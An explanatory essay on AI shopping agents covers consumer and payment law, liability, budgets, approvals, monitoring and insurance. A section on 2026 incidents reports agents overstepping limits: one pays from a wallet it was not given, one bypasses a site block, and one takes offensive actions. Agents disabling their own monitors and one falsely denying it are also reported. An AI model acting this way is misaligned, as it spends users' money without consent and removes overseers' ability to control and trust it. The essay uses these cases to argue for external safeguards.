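US laws that long predate language models mostly prevent a buyer from escaping a contract on the grounds that no human agreed to it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under UETA, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also upholds contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

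Under UETA, someone who makes an error while dealing with a shop's automated system can cancel the transaction if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must promptly tell the shop, return what they received and not have benefited from it.

This rule probably won't help much with agents. It covers errors "made by the individual", and it is unclear whether an error by the individual's own software counts. Most checkouts also show a review page before payment. That page gives the buyer a chance to correct the order, so the right to cancel no longer applies, even if only the agent saw the page.

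Another part of UETA could help buyers who use mandates. If two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can undo the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. Suppose an airline agrees to check mandates but skips the check and sells the agent a ticket the mandate ruled out. The buyer would have a good argument for canceling the sale. Nobody seems to have tested this in court.

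### The rule in Europe

EU law has required something close to a purchase confirmation since 2019. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a customer who pays online must usually pass a security check that the bank ties to a specific amount and payee. The bank must make the customer aware of both, and if either changes, the approval becomes invalid. AP2's procedure for purchases made with the person present fits this rule well, since a higher fare requires a new signature.

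Standing conditions fit less well, because a person who approves "up to $400" hasn't approved a specific amount. Banks can skip the check for payments up to €30, but they must require it again after either five such payments in a row or a total of €100, depending on which limit they use. A dish soap refill could therefore go through without a check, but a flight generally couldn't.

A shop can also charge a card later under an agreement that the customer authenticated at the start, as subscription services do. If that agreement didn't specify the exact amount, the customer has eight weeks to ask the bank for a refund of a charge that was higher than they could reasonably have expected. This would help people whose agents buy while they are away, but it wouldn't cover mistakes such as a ticket bought for the wrong day at a normal price.

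EU customers lose at most €50 to unauthorized payments unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record that someone used the card isn't always enough to prove that the customer consented, so European buyers have a better chance than Americans of recovering money an agent spent without permission. Buyers who gave the agent their banking password might lose that protection, because a bank could call that gross negligence.

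### Canceling the order

A right to cancel is more useful than a dispute because the buyer doesn't have to prove that anyone did anything wrong. EU shoppers can return most goods they buy online within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they often pay for return shipping. Since June 2026, sellers have also had to provide an online function for cancelling. Cancelling a wrong order for a $60 pair of shoes could reduce the loss to a few dollars. The right doesn't cover flights, hotel rooms for particular dates, food that spoils quickly or custom-made goods, so buyers lack it for many of the purchases where a mistake costs most.

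US buyers have no general right to return online purchases, so they depend on each shop's policy. Flights are a partial exception. If a customer books at least a week before departure, the airline must either allow cancellation without penalty within 24 hours or hold the fare for 24 hours without payment. This rule applies to bookings made directly with the airline, so a buyer may lose the protection if an agent books through a travel site.

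The 24-hour rule gives the buyer a second chance to check. If 3% of $400 tickets are wrong, the expected loss is $12 per ticket. If people catch half of the errors at a confirmation prompt, the loss falls to $6. If the buyer also reads the airline's email the same day, catches half of the remaining errors and cancels for free, it falls to $3. The last figure is a little optimistic, because a mistake missed once is probably harder than average to notice. Still, reading the email takes little effort, and an agent could remind the buyer to do it before the 24 hours run out.

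### Whom the record protects

A signed mandate helps the buyer when the purchase changes after approval. If the buyer approved $389 and the airline charged $429, the mandate and receipt prove the discrepancy. The mandate also helps if the agent switches hotels after the buyer approves one.

In most other disputes, the signed record helps everyone except the buyer. If the buyer approved a ticket for the wrong Friday, the airline, the bank and the agent's provider can all cite that approval. The documentation for UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business. Many of the errors covered earlier, such as misread requests and badly chosen products, happen before the buyer signs, so the record will often count against them.

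A confirmation prompt can still leave buyers better off. Suppose agents buy 1,000 tickets at $400 each, and 3% are wrong. Without prompts, the wrong tickets cost $12,000. An ordinary prompt stops about 39% of errors by the earlier estimate, which cuts the cost to $7,320, but the buyers have approved the remaining wrong tickets and will probably recover nothing. They would do better without the prompt only if they could then recover more than 39% of their losses. That seems unlikely under US law, since they gave the agent access. When buyers are tired, prompts stop only 11% of errors, so they would do better without prompts if they could recover more than 11% of their losses, which a European buyer plausibly could.

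Wagman suggests settling liability in advance, for example by asking who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The card industry did something similar when it made whichever party hadn't adopted chip cards pay for certain kinds of fraud. By this test, the shop should pay when it charges more than the order it signed, and the agent's provider should pay when the agent misreads a clear request or buys without asking. The buyer is often best placed to catch a wrong date on a clear approval screen, but not a fee that the screen left out.

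Existing law puts limited pressure on providers to move in this direction. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, cover software, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a wasted fare. Private protocols may not settle who bears the loss either because, as Wagman points out, every company that helps write them would rather someone else took it.

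If providers had to pay for mistakes that their approval screens didn't show, they would have a strong reason to improve those screens. At present, providers control what the person sees, and a vague prompt that someone quickly approves can protect the provider about as well as a clear one.

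## How longer tasks change deployment and risk

Most of the protections described so far assume that an agent makes one purchase and a person approves it. An agent that works for hours without stopping to check in with a person may make a dozen purchases on one request. That gives it more chances to lose money, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. The person also has far more to review at the end. Total losses can therefore grow even as agents become more accurate.

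An always-on assistant such as a dot can already work all night, although its 50% horizon for web errands is probably nearer ten minutes.

### One request, ten payments

Suppose the person who wanted the Boston flight asks the agent to arrange the whole week in Seattle for a family. The agent makes ten nonrefundable payments, totaling $3,000, for flights, a hotel, a rental car, ferry tickets and so on. If each payment has a 3% chance of being wrong, and the mistakes are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong.

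Some mistakes will lead to others. If the agent enters March 19 instead of March 12 for the flight, it will probably book the hotel, the car and the ferry for the wrong week too. The bookings then agree with each other, so nothing looks wrong. A 3% chance of getting the date wrong on a $400 flight is an expected loss of $12. If the same mistake carries through all $3,000 of bookings, the expected loss is $90. If people notice half of the errors they are asked about, a question about the date before the first payment saves an average of $45, compared with $6 if the flight were the only purchase. An early question about a detail that later bookings depend on can therefore prevent more loss than several questions at the end.

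Long runs also make agents more likely to forget their instructions, as OpenAI found with its own models. After a series of incidents, the company paused internal use of a new model and rebuilt its safeguards, partly to monitor whole runs. On the Seattle trip, the agent might forget by the ninth payment that the person's first message said "nothing over $500 without asking". A card limit would still work then, because it doesn't depend on the model's memory.

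### Reviewing hours of work

Han's web agent could take up to 80 steps in 30 minutes. At that pace, a four-hour run would have 640 steps, and reviewing them at five seconds each would take 53 minutes. Hardly anyone would do this to save an afternoon of booking. Reading ten orders at half a minute each would take only five minutes, but the orders don't show which offers the agent ignored or where it sent the family's passport numbers.

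A useful record would fall between the two. It could list every payment, every site that received personal details, the best offers the agent rejected for the main bookings, and anything that failed. It should come from the shops' receipts where possible. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog started in spring 2026, has 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped and deceived. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

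A late review can also leave little time to undo a purchase. US airlines generally have to allow free cancellation for 24 hours after booking, so if the agent books a flight at midnight and the person reads the record the next evening, only a few hours remain to cancel for free.

### Fewer errors, larger losses

The total loss is the number of purchases, times the share that are wrong, times the average loss on a wrong one. This table uses invented figures for one customer:

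| | Today | With a better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases per year | 50 | 1,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 3% | 0.6% |
| Wrong purchases per year | 1.5 | 6 |
| Total loss, at $40 each | $60 | $240 |

Errors per purchase fall fivefold but purchases rise twentyfold, so losses rise fourfold, to $240. The increase is larger if the customer also stops approving orders. If approvals prevent 39% of errors today, the current loss is about $37, and the rise to $240 is more than sixfold.

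The customer could still be much better off. If each purchase saves five minutes, worth $2.50 at $30 an hour, the time saved is worth $125 today and $2,500 with the better agent. A rising total is therefore a poor reason by itself to keep agents from buying more. But an average doesn't show how losses are spread across customers. Most might lose nothing while a few miss a family event, and those few could include someone who gains little from the agent.

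Losses could also hit many users of the same agent at once. People shopping for themselves make plenty of mistakes, but rarely the same one at the same time. If a million people use the same agent and a large shop moves the quantity box on its order page, the agent could mistakenly order ten bottles of dish soap for thousands of them on the same day.

### From approvals to budgets

If an agent asked before every purchase, someone with 1,000 purchases a year would have to answer about 20 requests a week. They could instead set a budget, have the agent stop only for exceptions, and review the other purchases later, much as a manager supervises an employee with a company card.

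A budget limits how much a person can lose, however many mistakes the agent makes. The maximum loss is the budget for each period multiplied by the number of periods between reviews. With a budget of $50 a week and a review every four weeks, the person can lose at most $200, minus the value of anything they can return. Card limits and mandates can enforce the budget.

The exceptions decide how well the arrangement works. For household shopping, the agent might have to stop for any of these:

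- a seller the person has never used
- a price more than 20% above the last one
- a substitute for the requested item
- a new subscription
- a request for personal details that the order doesn't need
- a site that refuses access to agents

Ordinary software can check the seller and the price against past orders. The model has to detect most other warning signs, so it will sometimes miss them.

The list for later review should put the orders with the nearest return deadlines first. With spot checks alone, a mistake that the agent repeats every week will last ten weeks on average if a person checks one small order in five and notices half of the errors. Software that flags repeat orders and rising totals would catch many such mistakes much sooner.

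| Purchase | Supervision that suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nonrefundable flight, event ticket or deposit | Approve each order | The loss is large and hard to recover |
| Gift, or a hotel for a special occasion | Answer questions early, then approve the order | Only the person knows what would suit |
| Fare that may sell out | Approve named flights and a maximum price in advance | Waiting could lose the fare |
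| Groceries, pet food or printer ink | Set a weekly budget with exceptions | Orders are small, and past ones show what the person likes |
| Clothes with free returns, or a room with free cancellation | Set a budget, then review before the deadline | The person can undo a mistake cheaply |
| Subscription | Approve the sign-up and any price rise | A small first payment can hide a large total |

A person can supervise a type of purchase less closely once the agent has handled it well several times. Groceries, for example, might need approval for the first month and only a budget after that.

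### What long-running agents did in 2026

Budgets and exceptions work only if the agent stays within them, and in 2026 developers published many cases where agents didn't. OpenAI had listed 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

The case closest to shopping happened during a test on June 26, when a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and made a payment from it to finish its task. The model's written reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In another June case, a model's reasoning included doubts about whether its actions were ethical, but it still went on to download 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it.

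OpenAI didn't discover the wallet payment until September. A shopper who found a wrong order that late would have missed almost every return deadline.

In October, two OpenAI agents given routine instructions disabled monitoring. On October 3, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Someone had told it earlier not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while making one program match another, then told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen several agents launch software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

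OpenAI says that the agents may simply have been too persistent, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet. Whatever the cause, a shopper who tells an agent "don't message me tonight" because they want a quiet evening might find that the agent took it as permission to buy a $400 fare without asking. Software outside the model should therefore hold the payment until the person approves it, however the agent interprets its instructions.

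In a September report, Anthropic described similar behavior in cybersecurity exercises where Claude models acted against real systems. The company thought this was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. Claude never tried to hide what it had done, and in some cases it tried to stop the task. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the exercise wasn't a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

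These cases show that leading models sometimes notice a limit, question whether they may cross it, and cross it anyway. An agent that hits a shop's block or a declined card is in a similar position. The cases don't show how often agents overstep, because they include only failures. Many come from training and testing, where a model may have more freedom than a shopping product would give it. Companies that publish their failures also look worse than those that don't.

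### Shops that refuse agents

A shop can decide to refuse all agents, and a lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity is testing how much the law supports that decision. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it didn't want such agents in its store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would let Amazon block it, so Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

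On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the reasoning. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The court held that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant is a tool. Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, so it is the user who accesses the store. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could criminalize people for merely using an AI browser.

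The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Amazon tried again to have Perplexity barred, but in the latest ruling, on September 10, the court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

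The ruling is a narrow victory for agents. The court said it was not creating a new legal regime for them, and it left open whether a different technical design would change the result. Longer tasks make such a design more useful. A dot, for example, runs on its own cloud computer, so it can keep working after the person closes their laptop. But the developer's computers may then contact the shop directly, which could count as access by the developer.

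Shops can also still enforce their terms of service. In an earlier case over automated copying from LinkedIn, the same appeals court sided with the data company hiQ under the hacking law, but LinkedIn later won on its user agreement and obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction. Amazon now seems to be taking the same approach. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law, and that Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

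The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse. Amazon told shoppers in a message that access by an unauthorized agent broke the terms they had agreed to as customers. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, lists security, privacy and transparency among Amazon's reasons. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' logins. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

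Some of Amazon's objections are commercial. It complained that agents bypass the personalized parts of its pages, where a shop does much of its selling. Still, a shop has good reasons to want to know when software is placing an order, especially if it will have to handle the return. Shoppers face a risk too, because the terms bind the account holder. If an agent gets around a block, the shopper could be in breach of contract, even if they never asked it to do that. If a site refuses an agent, the agent should stop and tell the shopper.

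### Who should approve what

Some people would keep a person involved in every consequential action. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They oppose full autonomy in general but don't set a rule for shopping. Anthropic goes further and bans its browser agent from making purchases.

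The best argument for this view is that permission has to come from outside the agent. The model that used the stranger's wallet had considered whether it had permission and concluded that it did. A person at the payment step can refuse the purchase or consent to it, and even a perfectly accurate agent would still need that consent.

A written rule isn't enough to achieve this, though. OpenAI's published rules already tell its models to ask before an irreversible action, but *V&V takes on OpenAI’s long-horizon incidents* points out that a model broke that rule in one of the long-run incidents. Enforcing the rule with software would solve that problem, but asking would still cost money. In the example with 1,000 purchases, asking about every one costs $250 a year at 25 cents each and saves $120 if the person notices half of the errors. Someone who answers 20 requests a week may well notice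 fewer.

Wagman's idea of an instruction to ask before anything nonrefundable would grade an agent's freedom by what is at stake, much as Horvitz's LookOut did. The case for grading is that most of the money at risk tends to sit in a few purchases. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 purchases cost $10 each and the other 50 cost $610 each, which keeps the average at $40:

| Policy | Cost of asking | Expected loss prevented |
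|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 1,000 | $250 | $120 |
| Ask about the 50 expensive ones | $12.50 | $91.50 |
| Never ask | $0 | $0 |

Asking about 5% of the purchases prevents about three quarters of the loss that asking about everything would.

This only works if someone grades the purchase correctly beforehand. A free trial that looks trivial can become a $300 subscription, and sending a passport number costs nothing at the time. If the agent does the grading, it can also rationalize a lower grade, much as the model did with the "abandoned" wallet. Fixed rules on price, seller and refundability avoid this, but they work badly when shops don't label their terms clearly. These problems are serious for unusual purchases but fairly minor for groceries.

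A third group expects automated monitors to take over most approvals. Anthropic has already moved in this direction for coding, with the automatic reviewer that blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. METR's catalog also supports this view. None of the agents in it had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. Monitors also don't get tired, so they suit long runs better than people do.

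The October cases weaken that argument, since two of OpenAI's agents did switch off or remove parts of their monitoring. A monitor may also flag an action only after it is complete, as OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* warns. Stopping the agent then won't recover a nonrefundable fare, so payments have to be checked before they go through. OpenAI, which has more experience with such monitors than almost anyone, said in September that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

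Insurance could cover losses from errors that monitors miss. Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, whose company insures AI agents, argue in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025) that insurers have a financial reason to measure risks and demand safeguards. Wrong purchases seem suited to insurance because most of the harm is money, which an insurer can repay. In the example, the expected loss is 24 cents per purchase, and a policy that repaid all of it might cost slightly more than that. Asking the user first costs 25 cents and prevents only half of the loss.

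But an insurer would need the missing error rates for customers' real purchases. It would also have to pay thousands of claims at once if a popular agent failed at a popular shop. Many claims would be hard to settle, because a customer who changed their mind about a hotel would have a reason to blame the agent's choice. The insurer could cut its expected loss from 24 cents per purchase to about 15 by requiring the customer to approve the 50 expensive orders. Insurance might therefore replace approvals for cheap items such as dish soap, while insurers require them for expensive ones such as flights.
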